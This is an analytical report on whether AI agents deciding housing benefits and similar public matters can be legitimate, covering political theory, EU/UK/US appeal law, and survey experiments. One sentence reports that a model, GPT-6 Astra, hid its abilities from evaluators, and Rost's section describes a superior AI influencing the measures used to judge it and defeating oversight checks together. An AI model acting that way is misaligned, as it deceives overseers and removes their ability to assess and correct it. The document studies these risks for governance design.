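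Most voters have little incentive to learn how government algorithms work. One vote almost never changes the result, and most people don't expect a child-protection or pre-trial algorithm to assess them. Chomanski cites attempts to involve residents in city planning through mapping software. These attempts failed to increase participation, probably because learning to use the software wasn't worth the effort. The people whom child-protection and pre-trial algorithms do assess often have the least money and time for training. He argues that counterfactual explanations don't solve the problem, because judging their accuracy takes technical skill. He concludes that governments have at least a presumptive duty not to use algorithms that the people most affected can't understand.

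He then defends using them anyway, by asking what the realistic alternative is. A queen named Oona has to decide whether a defendant is guilty. Ideally, she would weigh the evidence carefully and give her true reasons. The more realistic Oona is harsher when she is hungry or her polo team has lost, and wants to please the nobles. Chomanski compares three ways in which she might improve:

1. A sage who never explains herself advises Oona, who becomes more accurate but still makes the final decision.
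2. Oona develops a skill she can't put into words, and becomes more accurate still.
3. Auditors find that the sage alone is more accurate than the two together, so Oona defers to her whenever they disagree, and becomes as accurate as in the second case.

Chomanski thinks we would welcome the second change even though Oona can no longer explain some of her verdicts. The third change brings the same accuracy with no further loss of explanation, so he thinks we should accept it too. He also doubts that much transparency would be lost in practice. In one study he cites, judges setting bail said they considered many things, including an offender's ties to the community, but they mostly followed the prosecutor's recommendation. He suggests that voters would lose little from such systems, since they already don't understand how governments decide, and that we should ask whether the systems improve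 results.

The step from the second case to the third is the weakest because it changes who holds power, though Chomanski says the cases don't differ in other respects. Oona, who holds the office, still decides when she relies on her own wordless skill, but when she always defers, the decisions come from a sage nobody appointed.

His argument about voters is also less convincing when applied to the people a system affects. A voter may reasonably ignore the housing agent, but a claimant who could lose her home has good reason to understand its decision. She lacks time and money, and a free adviser could make up for much of that. The third case depends on "trustworthy independent auditors", and he assumes that the gain in accuracy doesn't come with more bias. A city would have to show that both conditions hold before it could use his argument, and to do that it would still need a record that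 others can check.

### Experts, bosses and equals

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund imagines replying to an expert who claims power, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but he denies that this alone gives them a right to rule, because others could reasonably refuse to accept them as the experts. Results still matter to him, and his own defence of democracy depends partly on its tendency to make good decisions.

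Stone and Mittelstadt make the same point with their example of a skilled investor, whose skill gives them no right to manage a friend's money. They add that being good at picking chess moves or the fastest supermarket queue doesn't entitle anyone to make those choices for other people.

Raz can agree about the friend, because people should plausibly decide for themselves how to manage their own money. Instrumentalists can also say that the example doesn't fit the housing claimant. Either a caseworker or an agent will decide her claim, so choosing the more accurate of the two takes no decision away from her. This seems right, so the friend example is much better evidence against an agent that managed claimants' spending than against one that worked out who qualifies.

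It still matters which outsider decides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example by A. John Simmons in which one state annexes another's territory against the inhabitants' will and then governs it well. Most people think the annexing state has no right to rule there. Instrumentalists, who hold that states earn authority by achieving urgent ends, reply that we react this way because real annexations bring injustice and violence. They could likewise say that letting anyone with a better program take over a benefits office would cause chaos. But if a software company broke into the city's system and decided claims for a year with fewer mistakes, the city would have a complaint even if no chaos followed. Instrumentalists have to say that this complaint is an illusion, which is hard to believe.

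Other critics challenge Raz's thesis itself. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, argues that better compliance is the wrong kind of reason for authority, since it may be sensible for me to do what you say even if you have no standing to demand it. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that the soundness of democratic decisions can't completely explain their authority. Hershovitz, in *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority*, denies that the thesis captures the conditions under which a democracy is legitimate. If they are right, a council's vote on what counts as income may have authority that a rule from a more accurate agent would lack.

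The instrumentalist can answer that theories based on assent have an awkward result too. If authority always required consent, people could refuse to obey a perfectly just state out of spite, or to enjoy its benefits without sharing its burdens. This is a good objection to requiring each person's actual consent, but not to democratic authorisation, which also binds the people who voted against a law.

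Instrumentalists find it harder to answer Christiano's demand that people be able to see that they are treated as equals. Even sincere people misjudge interests unlike their own, so a person who must trust that others have given her interests equal weight has reason to think they haven't. Christiano concludes that people need an equal say in making the law, a form of equal treatment that everyone can recognise despite their disagreements.

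If the agent's 300 errors were spread evenly over all groups but the city never published the figures, the cleaner would be treated as an equal without being able to see it. An instrumentalist could count this as a drawback and weigh it against the 500 wrong decisions that the agent avoids. Christiano would object that anyone weighing these things does so from their own point of view, which was the original problem. Here the city does not have to choose, because it can use the more accurate agent and publish its error rates by group. The two views conflict only if making an agent open to inspection would make it less accurate. In that case, sparing 500 households a wrong decision seems a strong reason to accept some loss of openness.

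### Central banks and courts

Governments already give great power to unelected people whose work few citizens understand. A central bank, for example, sets interest rates, which affect people's mortgage payments and whether they keep their jobs. Legislatures keep this power from politicians, who might be tempted to use it to boost the economy before an election.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) describes three checks on central banks. The banks publish minutes and hold press conferences, their heads must testify before legislators, and politicians choose who runs them next. Legislators who are less skilled at monetary policy than the bank can still, with help from staff economists, see whether it has met its inflation target and judge its explanation if it hasn't. The checks also work separately, so a bank whose reasoning is obscure may still have to answer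 to a committee.

Courts have different checks. Judges usually explain their decisions, higher courts can overturn them, and a legislature can often change the law that a court has interpreted. Rost notes that a diligent reader can, in principle, follow even a 200-page judgment.

These examples show that people can accept experts' power without voting on each decision or understanding all of it. But central banks and courts got their powers from a statute or constitution, so the examples don't show that accuracy alone gives anyone authority. The housing agent decides about individuals, as a court does, and those individuals have reason to want a hearing and an explanation. Yet a city is more likely to supervise it like a central bank, by setting a target and looking at the totals. Everyone can see when prices rise too fast, but the city won't know how many payments were wrongly stopped unless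 someone checks.

### Rost's six tests

Rost argues that all these checks assume that the people in charge of a system have minds roughly comparable to its own. He examines this assumption by imagining an AI far more capable than any human institution. It has power over one limited area, such as monitoring treaty compliance. Humans can legally override it and must reauthorise it regularly, and it is at least trying to do its job. He applies six tests, each of which he considers necessary.

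| Test | Question | Result for the imagined system |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Does it meet the conditions of a defensible theory of rightful authority? | Fails, and the solution needs new theory |
| Accountability | Can people see what it does, demand reasons and impose consequences? | Fails at present, but technical progress might help |
| Corrigibility | Can human institutions correct it or shut it down? | Unsolved, but technical progress might help |
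| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest its power over them? | Fails, and the solution needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government cannot cope? | Fails, but better institutions might help |
| Resilience | Can government carry on if it breaks down? | Fails, but better institutions might help |

Rost calls four of these failures structural, meaning that they would persist however anyone built the system: legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity and resilience.

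His argument about legitimacy depends on distinguishing opacity from incomprehensibility. A system is opaque if people cannot follow it because they lack the tools to interpret it, which better research might fix. It is incomprehensible if its reasoning is beyond human minds, so that people cannot follow it even with full access. Only incomprehensibility is a structural problem, and a system with that problem would fail any test that requires reasons citizens can assess, such as Rawls's.

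Rost considers Raz's account the most promising route to legitimacy for AI, because people can apply it by judging a system's results rather than its reasoning. But a vastly superior system might change the world so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without it. It could also predict how people would measure its success, then influence those measurements. Arneson's view has a similar problem. To know whether results are good, people need measures that reflect what they value, and the system might be the only one able to tell whether the measures do.

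Rost's other main finding is that the checks would fail together. A central bank's overseers can make up for one weak check with another. But assessing an AI system's reasons, judging its performance and contesting its decisions all require the ability to evaluate it independently, so people who lost that ability would lose all three checks at once.

Some of this follows from Rost's definition of a "radical" gap in ability, which is one where overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough for the usual checks to work. It is uncertain how far ahead a system must be before those checks fail. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. For example, a clerk who would never have spotted a hidden bank account among 10,000 files can confirm that it exists once an agent points to it. Rost also mentions that weaker systems can partly supervise stronger ones.

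Rost answers the charge that rule by a machine is bound to fail tests taken from democratic theory by pointing out that existing institutions get mixed results on the same tests. Central banks, for example, largely pass the accountability test. That is a fair answer, though it doesn't show that someone who rejects democratic theory should accept the tests. Rost suggests that a more permissive theory would have to base legitimacy on something like outcomes alone.

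### What already applies to the housing agent

The housing agent is very different from the system Rost imagines, because people can understand the reasons for its decisions even though parts of it may be opaque. Caseworkers can decide the same claims by hand and compare the results. The law usually settles the right answer, and anyone can check that 2,100 euros is more than 1,900. So Rost's argument that legitimacy and non-domination need new theory doesn't apply to the agent, which could still be legitimate on Raz's account if the city keeps a good record.

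His worry about a system that influences its own measurements partly applies here. GPT-6 Astra could hide its abilities from evaluators when pushed to, so a city should measure the agent's errors on real cases that it can't recognise as tests.

The tests of subsidiarity and resilience already matter. Rost describes how legislatures might hand a system one area after another, properly authorising each step, because it did well in the last. A council pleased with its housing agent could easily extend it to disability benefits and then to evictions. And if 40 cities use the same agent, one faulty update could stop payments in all of them at once.

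Overseers can also lose the ability to evaluate a system even if it doesn't become more capable. If the agent works well, the city may let its experienced caseworkers go. After ten years there might be nobody left who could decide a difficult claim by hand, check a sample of the agent's decisions or take over if the council switched it off. The city could prevent this by keeping enough caseworkers to decide several hundred randomly chosen claims a year without the agent's help. That would use up some of the savings, but without those decisions for comparison the city could no longer show that the agent makes fewer mistakes than people do.

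## Appeal, reversal and the legal rights of affected people

Even an AI agent that makes fewer mistakes than caseworkers will make some, and the people affected need a way to have them corrected. Contestability is the practical ability to challenge a decision, or the system behind it, and have it changed. On one account of legitimacy, contestability has much of the role that consent has in other accounts, because power can be rightful even over people who never agreed to it if they can contest it effectively.

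### Living at someone's mercy

Philip Pettit set out this account in *Republicanism* (1997), where he argues that people are free when nobody dominates them. One person dominates another if he can interfere arbitrarily in her choices, by which Pettit means without having to take account of her interests and opinions. A kind master who never interferes still dominates his slave, because he could start at any time. Similarly, even if a city's housing agent has always paid a claimant correctly, the city may dominate her if it could change the agent's instructions tomorrow and she could do nothing about it.

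Governments constantly interfere with people, for instance by taxing them. Pettit thinks that to make this acceptable, people must always be able to contest what governments do, and that consent can't take the place of this. He requires that decisions rest on considerations people can dispute, that people have a channel for disputing them, and that a proper forum hear their complaints. He later described voters as the law's authors and people who challenge the law as its editors.

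People consent to power before someone uses it over them and contest decisions afterwards. A claimant who signed nothing and voted against the council can be under rightful power if she can contest its decisions. Someone who did consent may still be dominated, for example if the form she signed waived her right to appeal. An explanation alone doesn't protect her either, because the city could explain fully and accurately why it stopped her payment and then refuse to read her reply. But she can hardly dispute a decision without knowing the reasons for it, so contestability depends on publicity.

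Being able to contest decisions doesn't seem to be enough to make them legitimate. If a company broke into a city's system and started deciding claims, even an excellent appeals office wouldn't give it the right to decide them. Pettit can agree, because he also requires equal influence over government.

Frank Lovett, who also defends freedom from domination, thinks power isn't arbitrary if effective rules that everyone knows constrain it. On his view, an agent that reliably applied a published income limit wouldn't dominate anyone, even if claimants couldn't appeal. But rules constrain the city only if someone can enforce them when it breaks them, and claimants usually do that by appealing.

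### The rules that apply

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* says a proper review requires an accessible way to complain, an impartial reviewer, and remedies that can change rules as well as results. For the claimant, that means being told that an agent made the decision, getting its reasons, having the decision reviewed by someone who can change it, and getting her money back. The city should then fix the rule. Four sets of rules provide some of these protections.

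| Rules | Whom they bind | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Articles 15 and 22 | Public bodies and firms handling personal data in the EU | Applied since 2018; amendments under negotiation |
| EU AI Act, Articles 26 and 86 | Deployers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk | Duties for deployers start on 2 December 2027 |
| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Public bodies and firms in the UK | Rules on automated decisions in force since February 2026 |
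| Memorandum M-25-21, which replaced M-24-10 | US federal agencies | Issued in April 2025, with a year to apply its safeguards |

In the EU, a claimant could first ask whether the city may use such an agent at all. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A deployer may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises them and protects the person's interests. The city has no contract with the claimant, and she can't freely consent if she would lose her rent money by refusing. So the city needs a law that authorises automated benefit decisions.

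The EU's Court of Justice interpreted Article 22 broadly in the *SCHUFA* case on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied a score for someone whose loan application a bank then refused. Asked to explain the score, SCHUFA cited trade secrecy and argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could ask only the bank for an explanation, and the bank didn't know how the score was calculated. The Court also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition, so it protects people even if they don't invoke it.

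This reasoning may extend to chains of agents. If the city's agent always accepts another company's answer that a transfer is income, that answer might count as a decision too. But *SCHUFA* was about a prediction of whether a person would pay, so it doesn't settle how the law treats a tool that classifies bank transfers.

The UK's 2025 Act is more permissive. It generally allows deployers to make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement if they provide safeguards, and keeps strict conditions mainly for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records.

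### Learning that an agent decided

The agent stops the claimant's payment on a Monday, and the letter notifying her arrives on Thursday. By then her landlord's bank may have recorded a missed payment. The letter may also omit decisions the agent made before stopping the payment, such as requesting only three months of bank records.

The GDPR requires deployers to tell people about automated decisions covered by Article 22, but generally at the time they collect the data. A line in the privacy notice someone received when they applied for a benefit two years ago might therefore be enough. Article 26 of the AI Act also requires deployers to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system, even if the system only assists an official. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that decide whether people qualify for essential public benefits.

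This duty was due to start in August 2026. In June, however, the European Parliament approved amendments, which its *AI Act* (2026) describes as maintaining the law's main provisions. Digital Policy Alert records that they entered into force on 27 July. They postponed the duties for systems of this kind to 2 December 2027, the date given in Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. Systems that public authorities already use by then may have until August 2030.

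In the UK, deployers must give people information about significant automated decisions made about them. In the US, M-24-10 required federal agencies to notify people when AI led to an adverse decision about them, such as a denial of benefits, but the later M-25-21 has no separate requirement of this kind.

Even when an authority sends a notice, people may not see it. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used an automated system called MiDAS to accuse tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud. A later review of about 22,000 fully automated findings showed that 93% were wrong. Many notices went to online accounts that people had stopped checking when their benefits ended, and some people learned of the accusation only when the state took money from their wages or tax refunds.

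### Getting reasons in time

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. If the agency claimed trade secrecy, it had to show the information to the regulator or court, which would weigh the agency's interests against hers.

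The word "actually" matters for an agent that chooses its own steps, because the claimant couldn't learn from a general description of its design which procedure it followed in her case. The city would need the log to tell her that. But the Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result, so the city might be able to send only a counterfactual that leaves out her sister's transfers.

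Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide that right, so it will mainly help people affected by decisions that an official signed on the basis of a system's output. Its starting date is less clear than Article 26's. Formally, it seems to have applied since August 2026, because the postponement covers the parts of the Act that define and regulate high-risk systems, and Article 86 is in a separate part on remedies. But the right depends on the system being high-risk, so a claimant probably can't rely on it before December 2027.

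Even a good explanation may arrive too late to help with an appeal. A deployer has a month to answer an Article 15 request and can extend this by two months if the request is complex. In Germany and the UK, a claimant usually has one month to challenge a benefit decision. She may have to appeal before she knows what to dispute, unless the decision letter already contains the reasons.

### Someone who can change the result

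If a deployer relies on a contract or consent, Article 22 entitles people to human intervention, a chance to give their view and a way to contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, Article 22 leaves the safeguards to that law, but the Court said in *SCHUFA* that such a law must provide at least the same three rights. The housing claimant should therefore have them too. The UK Act gives people all three whichever legal basis the deployer uses. M-25-21 directs US agencies to offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate. It is an instruction to agencies, so a claimant generally can't sue to enforce it.

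These rules don't ensure that the reviewer does more than confirm the agent's decision. Article 26 of the AI Act will require deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which is stricter than requiring only that a human be involved. In the UK, ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement, and might use them to approve very brief checks.

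The reviewer must be able to look beyond the file the agent compiled, since proof of the sister's loan may be in bank records that the agent never requested. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* recommends guaranteeing reviewers access to the records, including material about the model when the reasons depend on it.

An agent's speed also creates a backlog of reviews. Suppose it goes through 10,000 claims in a weekend and 500 people ask for a review. At three hours each, the reviews would take one official about 40 weeks. If the city used a second agent for the reviews, it may well repeat the first agent's mistake if both run on the same model. A better solution is to let the agent stop payments only as fast as officials can review complaints.

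Under the GDPR, the person who intervenes can work for the city, so people also need a way to appeal to a body outside it. *Artificial intelligence in the exercise of public authority and the democratic accountability* counts effective administrative and judicial review as part of democratic accountability, alongside genuine human oversight. A tribunal can usually overturn a benefit decision under ordinary administrative law, whether an AI agent or a caseworker made it.

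### Undoing the decision and its consequences

Suppose the claimant wins after three months and the city pays her the 1,800 euros it owes. By then, her landlord may have started eviction proceedings, and another office may have used the finding of undeclared income to cut her childcare support. The agent may also have saved a note that she hides income, which would affect her next claim.

The GDPR helps with some of this. People can have inaccurate data corrected, and the deployer must pass corrections on to everyone it gave the data to, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. So the city should correct the agent's note and tell the childcare office, but the childcare decision stays in place until that office changes it. The landlord could tell he hadn't been paid without any data from the city, so correcting the data doesn't fix that problem. The claimant can seek compensation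 if the city broke data protection law, but misreading housing law isn't necessarily a breach.

The easiest way to avoid these consequences is to hear her before the payment stops. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution entitles people on welfare to a hearing before the state ends their payments, because they might otherwise have nothing to live on while they wait for one. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, it held that a hearing afterwards was enough for disability benefits. The court weighed the person's interest, the risk of error and the value of further safeguards, and the government's interest, including cost. Housing benefit seems closer to welfare, since the claimant needs it to pay rent.

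A prior hearing would also cost less with an agent than it did in 1970. The agent could send the claimant the proposed decision and its reasons, give her 14 days to reply, and pass any dispute to an official. Claimants who qualify would still get a decision within minutes.

### Repairing the rule

Winning an appeal doesn't necessarily help others affected by the same system. In 2020, software that the Swedish city of Gothenburg used to assign school places measured distance in a straight line, ignoring the river between some children and their schools. Hundreds of children got places at schools that were hard to reach. Parents could appeal their own child's placement, but when one of them, the researcher Charlotta Kronblad, challenged the whole system, she lost because the courts left it to her to prove that it was unlawful, and she didn't have the code. Vinge and Fjaestad (2025) argue in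 *Algorithmic Rule*, which includes a chapter by Kronblad, that such scandals happen mostly because institutions weren't prepared for the technology, not because of programmers.

If a city's AI agent treats family loans as income, there may be no line of code to correct, as there was in Gothenburg. The city could instruct the agent not to count loans, but the agent might then accept every transfer described as a loan, or start treating wages from relatives differently. The city would have to test the instruction on old cases, then reopen every case where the agent had made the original mistake.

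None of the four sets of rules gives a successful claimant the right to demand this. European data protection authorities can order a deployer to change or stop unlawful processing, and M-25-21 requires US agencies to stop using high-impact AI that doesn't meet its minimum practices, unless a senior official grants a waiver. But a rule can be bad housing policy and still comply with both sets of requirements. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* proposes a public register of appeals, their outcomes and the rule changes that followed, and a right to submit petitions for amendments, which officials must answer. This would turn a single claimant's objection into a question about policy, much as Pettit's comparison with editors suggests.

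### Whether Article 22 has changed

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus package. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The proposal would instead set out when automated decisions are allowed, and would establish that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This last change matters most to firms, because the fact that a landlord could read 20 applications himself would no longer rule out using an agent.

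The change had not become law by mid-November 2026. An early draft in the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to drop it, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In June, a joint draft report by two parliamentary committees also largely preserved the GDPR's safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed position on 21 October, but talks can't begin until the Parliament adopts its own position, as Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* explains. That article's summary of the Council's position mentions no change to Article 22.

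Access to reasons may be at greater risk. The Commission also wanted to let deployers refuse access requests made for purposes other than data protection, which could have included a claimant's search for evidence for her appeal. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the Council's narrower version would treat a request as excessive if the deployer can show "an abusive intention", for example when someone sends many similar requests solely to cause harm. People use access requests in other disputes too. Turki's *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (2026) gives the example of Uber drivers defending their rights as workers. It also reports that a European Trade Union Institute study found that the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights.

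### People these rights leave out

People can't challenge a decision they never learn about. Article 22 applies to a rejected flat applicant whether or not she knows an agent made the decision, but she won't ask for the agent's reasons if she thinks the landlord preferred someone else.

The claimant's sister has some rights, because the agent processed her data. The city may have to tell her that it obtained records of her transfers, and she can ask it to correct them. But she can't contest the benefit decision, even if she has to send more money because of it. The claimant's landlord and children are in much the same position. Article 86 gives a right to people "subject to" a decision, which probably excludes those who are harmed by its effects on someone else. It would be impractical to let everyone with an interest in a claim appeal it. But the city could accept evidence from anyone whose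 data the agent relied on, so that the sister could confirm the money was a loan.

Private deployers are harder to challenge. The GDPR applies to them, and courts have enforced it. In 2023 Amsterdam's Court of Appeal ruled that Uber's deactivations of drivers' accounts counted as automated decisions because the human involvement had been little more than symbolic. A landlord's AI agent that rejects applicants by itself probably makes significant decisions too. But the AI Act's high-risk list doesn't include tenant screening as such, so Articles 26 and 86 will cover the agent only if it does something on the list, such as assessing creditworthiness. M-25-21 doesn't apply to landlords. In the US, an older rule may help a rejected applicant more than any of the new rules on AI. A landlord who rejects someone because of a tenant-screening report must tell her which company supplied it, and she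 can dispute errors with that company.

Even if she wins, someone else may already live in the flat. The landlord could put her first in line for the next one, but the law rarely requires this. When a few companies screen most of a city's tenants, an outside body should be able to review their decisions. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* suggests an internal appeal unit backed by an ombudsman, tribunal or regulator, and says the company must not decide which cases reach that outside body. Otherwise the company would still have the kind of control that Pettit objects to.

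### Who bears the burden of appealing

A right to appeal is most useful to people with time, money and confidence. In *Administrative Burden* (2018), Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan divide the burdens of dealing with the state into learning what to do, complying with its demands, and enduring the stress and stigma involved. A claimant who has just lost the benefit that paid her rent faces all three. Someone who works nights, reads the local language badly or fears losing other benefits may reasonably decide not to appeal.

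An appeal system can leave most wrong decisions uncorrected. Suppose the agent wrongly stops 300 payments. Half of those affected realise the decision was wrong, 40% of these appeal, and 80% of the appeals succeed, so the city corrects 48 mistakes. It could truthfully report that few people complained and that most of these appeals succeeded, but neither figure would show that 252 households were still without their money.

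The right to appeal may protect even people who never use it, because a caseworker who dislikes being overruled takes more care when anyone could challenge a decision. An AI agent doesn't become more careful for this reason, so the protection depends on the people who run the agent. They will notice its errors only if enough people appeal or someone studies the appeals that arrive.

Several remedies would shift the burden to the city. It could keep paying until it has reviewed an appeal. If 200 people whose payments the agent had rightly stopped also appealed, and each review took two months, this would cost the city 240,000 euros at 600 euros a month per person, some of which it could recover. American credit card law similarly lets cardholders withhold a disputed amount while the card company investigates. The city could also pay for independent advisers, and treat its failure to answer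 on time as a decision in the claimant's favour.

The GDPR lets people ask a non-profit body to bring complaints for them, and allows EU countries to let such bodies complain without being asked. The second option could help rejected tenants who don't know that an agent screened them, because a tenants' association could investigate the agent without first finding a victim.

The most useful remedy may be to use each successful appeal to correct the same mistake in other cases. If one claimant proved that the agent had treated a loan as income, the city could search the agent's logs for other family transfers and ask those claimants about them. If 120 of the 300 mistakes had the same cause, one appeal could lead the city to correct all 120. Logs make this search much easier than paper files and caseworkers' memories would. The city would still need random checks to find the other 180 mistakes.

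## What people judge legitimate when researchers ask them

Many people wronged by an AI agent never appeal, so researchers have to ask people what they think of such agents. They usually ask about invented cases and measure perceived legitimacy or something close to it, such as trust or perceived fairness.

### How a vignette experiment works

To find out whether people mind an AI agent deciding on housing benefit, researchers might write a vignette, a short story about a claimant whose payment stops. A random half of the participants read that a caseworker made the decision, and the other half read that an agent did. The story is otherwise identical, so a clear difference in how the two groups rate the decision presumably comes from who made it. Researchers can also vary several features at once, such as the stakes, the error rate and the explanation, and work out how much each one affects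 the ratings.

Randomisation makes these experiments good at finding causes. But participants read only a few sentences about a decision that doesn't affect them, and they know only what the researchers tell them. The questions also differ between studies. Someone might trust the benefits office and still deny that it has any right to use an agent, so a study of trust is only indirect evidence about legitimacy.

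### Politicians, an AI system or both

In April 2019, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked 572 members of a German volunteer panel about the EU's annual budget. Everyone saw the same pie chart of spending. One group read that EU politicians alone decided the budget, another that an AI system alone did, and the rest that politicians passed a budget the AI had suggested. Participants answered on five-point scales.

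| What participants rated | AI alone, compared with politicians alone | AI suggests and politicians decide, compared with politicians alone |
|---|---|---|
| Whether citizens had a say | −0.49 | −0.26 |
| Whether the process was fair and appropriate | −0.35 | No clear difference |
| Whether it would achieve the EU's goals | −0.22 | No clear difference |
| Whether they accepted the decision | −0.35 | No clear difference |

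People liked the same budget less if an AI had set it. Starke and Lünich had expected participants to think the AI better than politicians at achieving the EU's goals, but participants thought it worse. The politicians themselves scored only 1.9 out of 5 for giving citizens a say, though. Participants read that the AI would use all available data to deliver optimal results, without being told what counted as optimal. They might have been more willing to accept an AI with a stated aim. They also weren't typical of the public, since 59% had a tertiary education.

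In other settings, people don't object to a machine making the decision, or even prefer it. Min Kyung Lee found in 2018 that people thought an algorithm about as fair as a manager at scheduling work, but less fair at hiring. Frank Marcinkowski and colleagues found in 2020 that German students rated an algorithm as fairer than people at deciding university admissions. People's views seem to depend on whether a task calls for judgement, and perhaps also on how much they trust the humans who would otherwise do it.

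### Errors and oversight

For *Governing algorithmic decisions* (2022), Waldman and Martin recruited 599 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant read 30 vignettes and rated their agreement with the statement "This decision is legitimate" on a slider from −100 to 100. About half read only about decisions made by people, and the rest read only about decisions made by a computer program. The decisions ranged from which potholes to repair to which prisoners to parole, and between 10% and 50% of them were wrong.

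Participants rated the program lower when the stakes were higher, with an average of 1.9 for potholes and −13.5 for parole. The error rate made a bigger difference. The program averaged 17.7 when it was wrong 10% of the time and −25.6 when it was wrong half the time. Errors lowered ratings of human deciders even more, by 14.8 points for every ten-percentage-point increase in the error rate, compared with 10.8 points for the program.

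The vignettes about the program also varied what the organisation did to supervise it.

| Who decided | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Program, with a professional overseeing it | 8.9 |
| Program, with citizens notified | −3.9 |
| People | −8.7 |
| Program, with neither oversight nor notice | −26.4 |

The apparent preference for supervised machines over people may only reflect the presence of a supervisor, because the vignettes about people never mentioned supervision. A fairer test would give the human deciders a supervisor too.

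The benefit of oversight is also odd, because the researchers assigned error rates at random, so programs with an overseer were wrong as often, on average, as programs without one. Participants may have valued having a person accountable for the decision, and the effect was largest for parole and policing, where that would matter most. But the result also supports Green's warning that human oversight can make a faulty algorithm look acceptable.

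The effect of oversight may not be general. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* tested explanations, human oversight and contestability with 267 people in a loan scenario. People saw the procedure as fairer when they could contest the decision, and felt more fairly informed when they were given explanations, but there was no evidence that oversight made any difference. A study of that size could miss a modest effect, and fairness is not the same as legitimacy, so the two results don't flatly contradict each other.

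Notice also has a mixed record. In the vignettes about public decisions, giving notice made decisions seem more legitimate than doing nothing. But in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (Martin and Waldman, 2022), which studied decisions by firms, notices and impact statements generally didn't make the decisions seem more legitimate. A landlord should still tell applicants that an agent reads their applications, but he shouldn't expect them to think better of him for it.

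### More trust and less control

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, analysed answers from 1,198 people in the United Kingdom, a sample they built to resemble the population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant read one vignette about tax, one about welfare benefits and one about bail. Some vignettes described how officials do the work now. Others described an AI system doing it and the benefits this would bring. The rest added one of three problems to those benefits:

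- **Dependency:** the government loses the staff and skills to manage without the AI.
- **Contestability:** people can't fully challenge what the AI decides.
- **Assessability:** nobody can easily see how the AI reaches its decisions.

When participants read only about the benefits, their trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, but their sense that they were losing control also rose, from 4.14 to 4.50. A city that surveyed claimants only about trust would conclude that they welcomed its agent, and would miss that they also felt less in control.

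When participants also read about a problem, trust fell below its level for human officials, and the sense of losing control rose to about 5.4, whichever problem it was. Between 66% and 71% of them wanted the state to use less AI. Wuttke and colleagues fear a "failure by success", in which people come to trust AI because of early gains in efficiency, then lose that trust as they learn about its drawbacks.

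The experiment didn't follow anyone over time, so it can't show that this will happen. Participants also read about the AI's advantages but only a plain description of the officials' work, so some of the extra trust may have come from the favorable description. Nobody read about officials whose decisions are hard to challenge, or about an AI with a good appeals process. The results therefore show that people dislike AI they can't contest, but not that a right to appeal would win them over.

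The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that a hypothetical right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly and didn't change their basic opposition to it. Perhaps they doubted that an appeal would help.

### AI agents as the deciders

None of these vignettes describes a system that gathers its own evidence, interprets it and then acts. There seems to be no published experiment yet in which people rate a decision made by such an AI agent. Researchers have recently studied AI that helps people decide together instead, as in the experiment on proxies by Anthis and colleagues.

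*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes a system in which an AI interviewer asks people about experiences that bear on a policy, and a display then shows the policy's likely support alongside those experiences. In a randomised experiment with 181 participants, using the display increased perceived legitimacy, trust and understanding of other people's views, even though every participant saw decisions that went against their own preferences. Political scientists call people's acceptance of decisions they opposed "losers' consent". This is a single, fairly small study, and the decisions reflected people's views rather than the AI's. It gives some reason to think that a resident who lost a vote on the housing agent's rules would accept the rules more readily after hearing from the families they help.

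It is hard to predict how people would rate an AI agent as a decision-maker. An agent that asks a claimant about transfers from her sister and considers her answer may seem more like a caseworker than a scoring program does. But she may also find the agent more alarming than a scoring program, because it can open her bank records and stop her payment by itself.

### Reasons that inform and reasons that persuade

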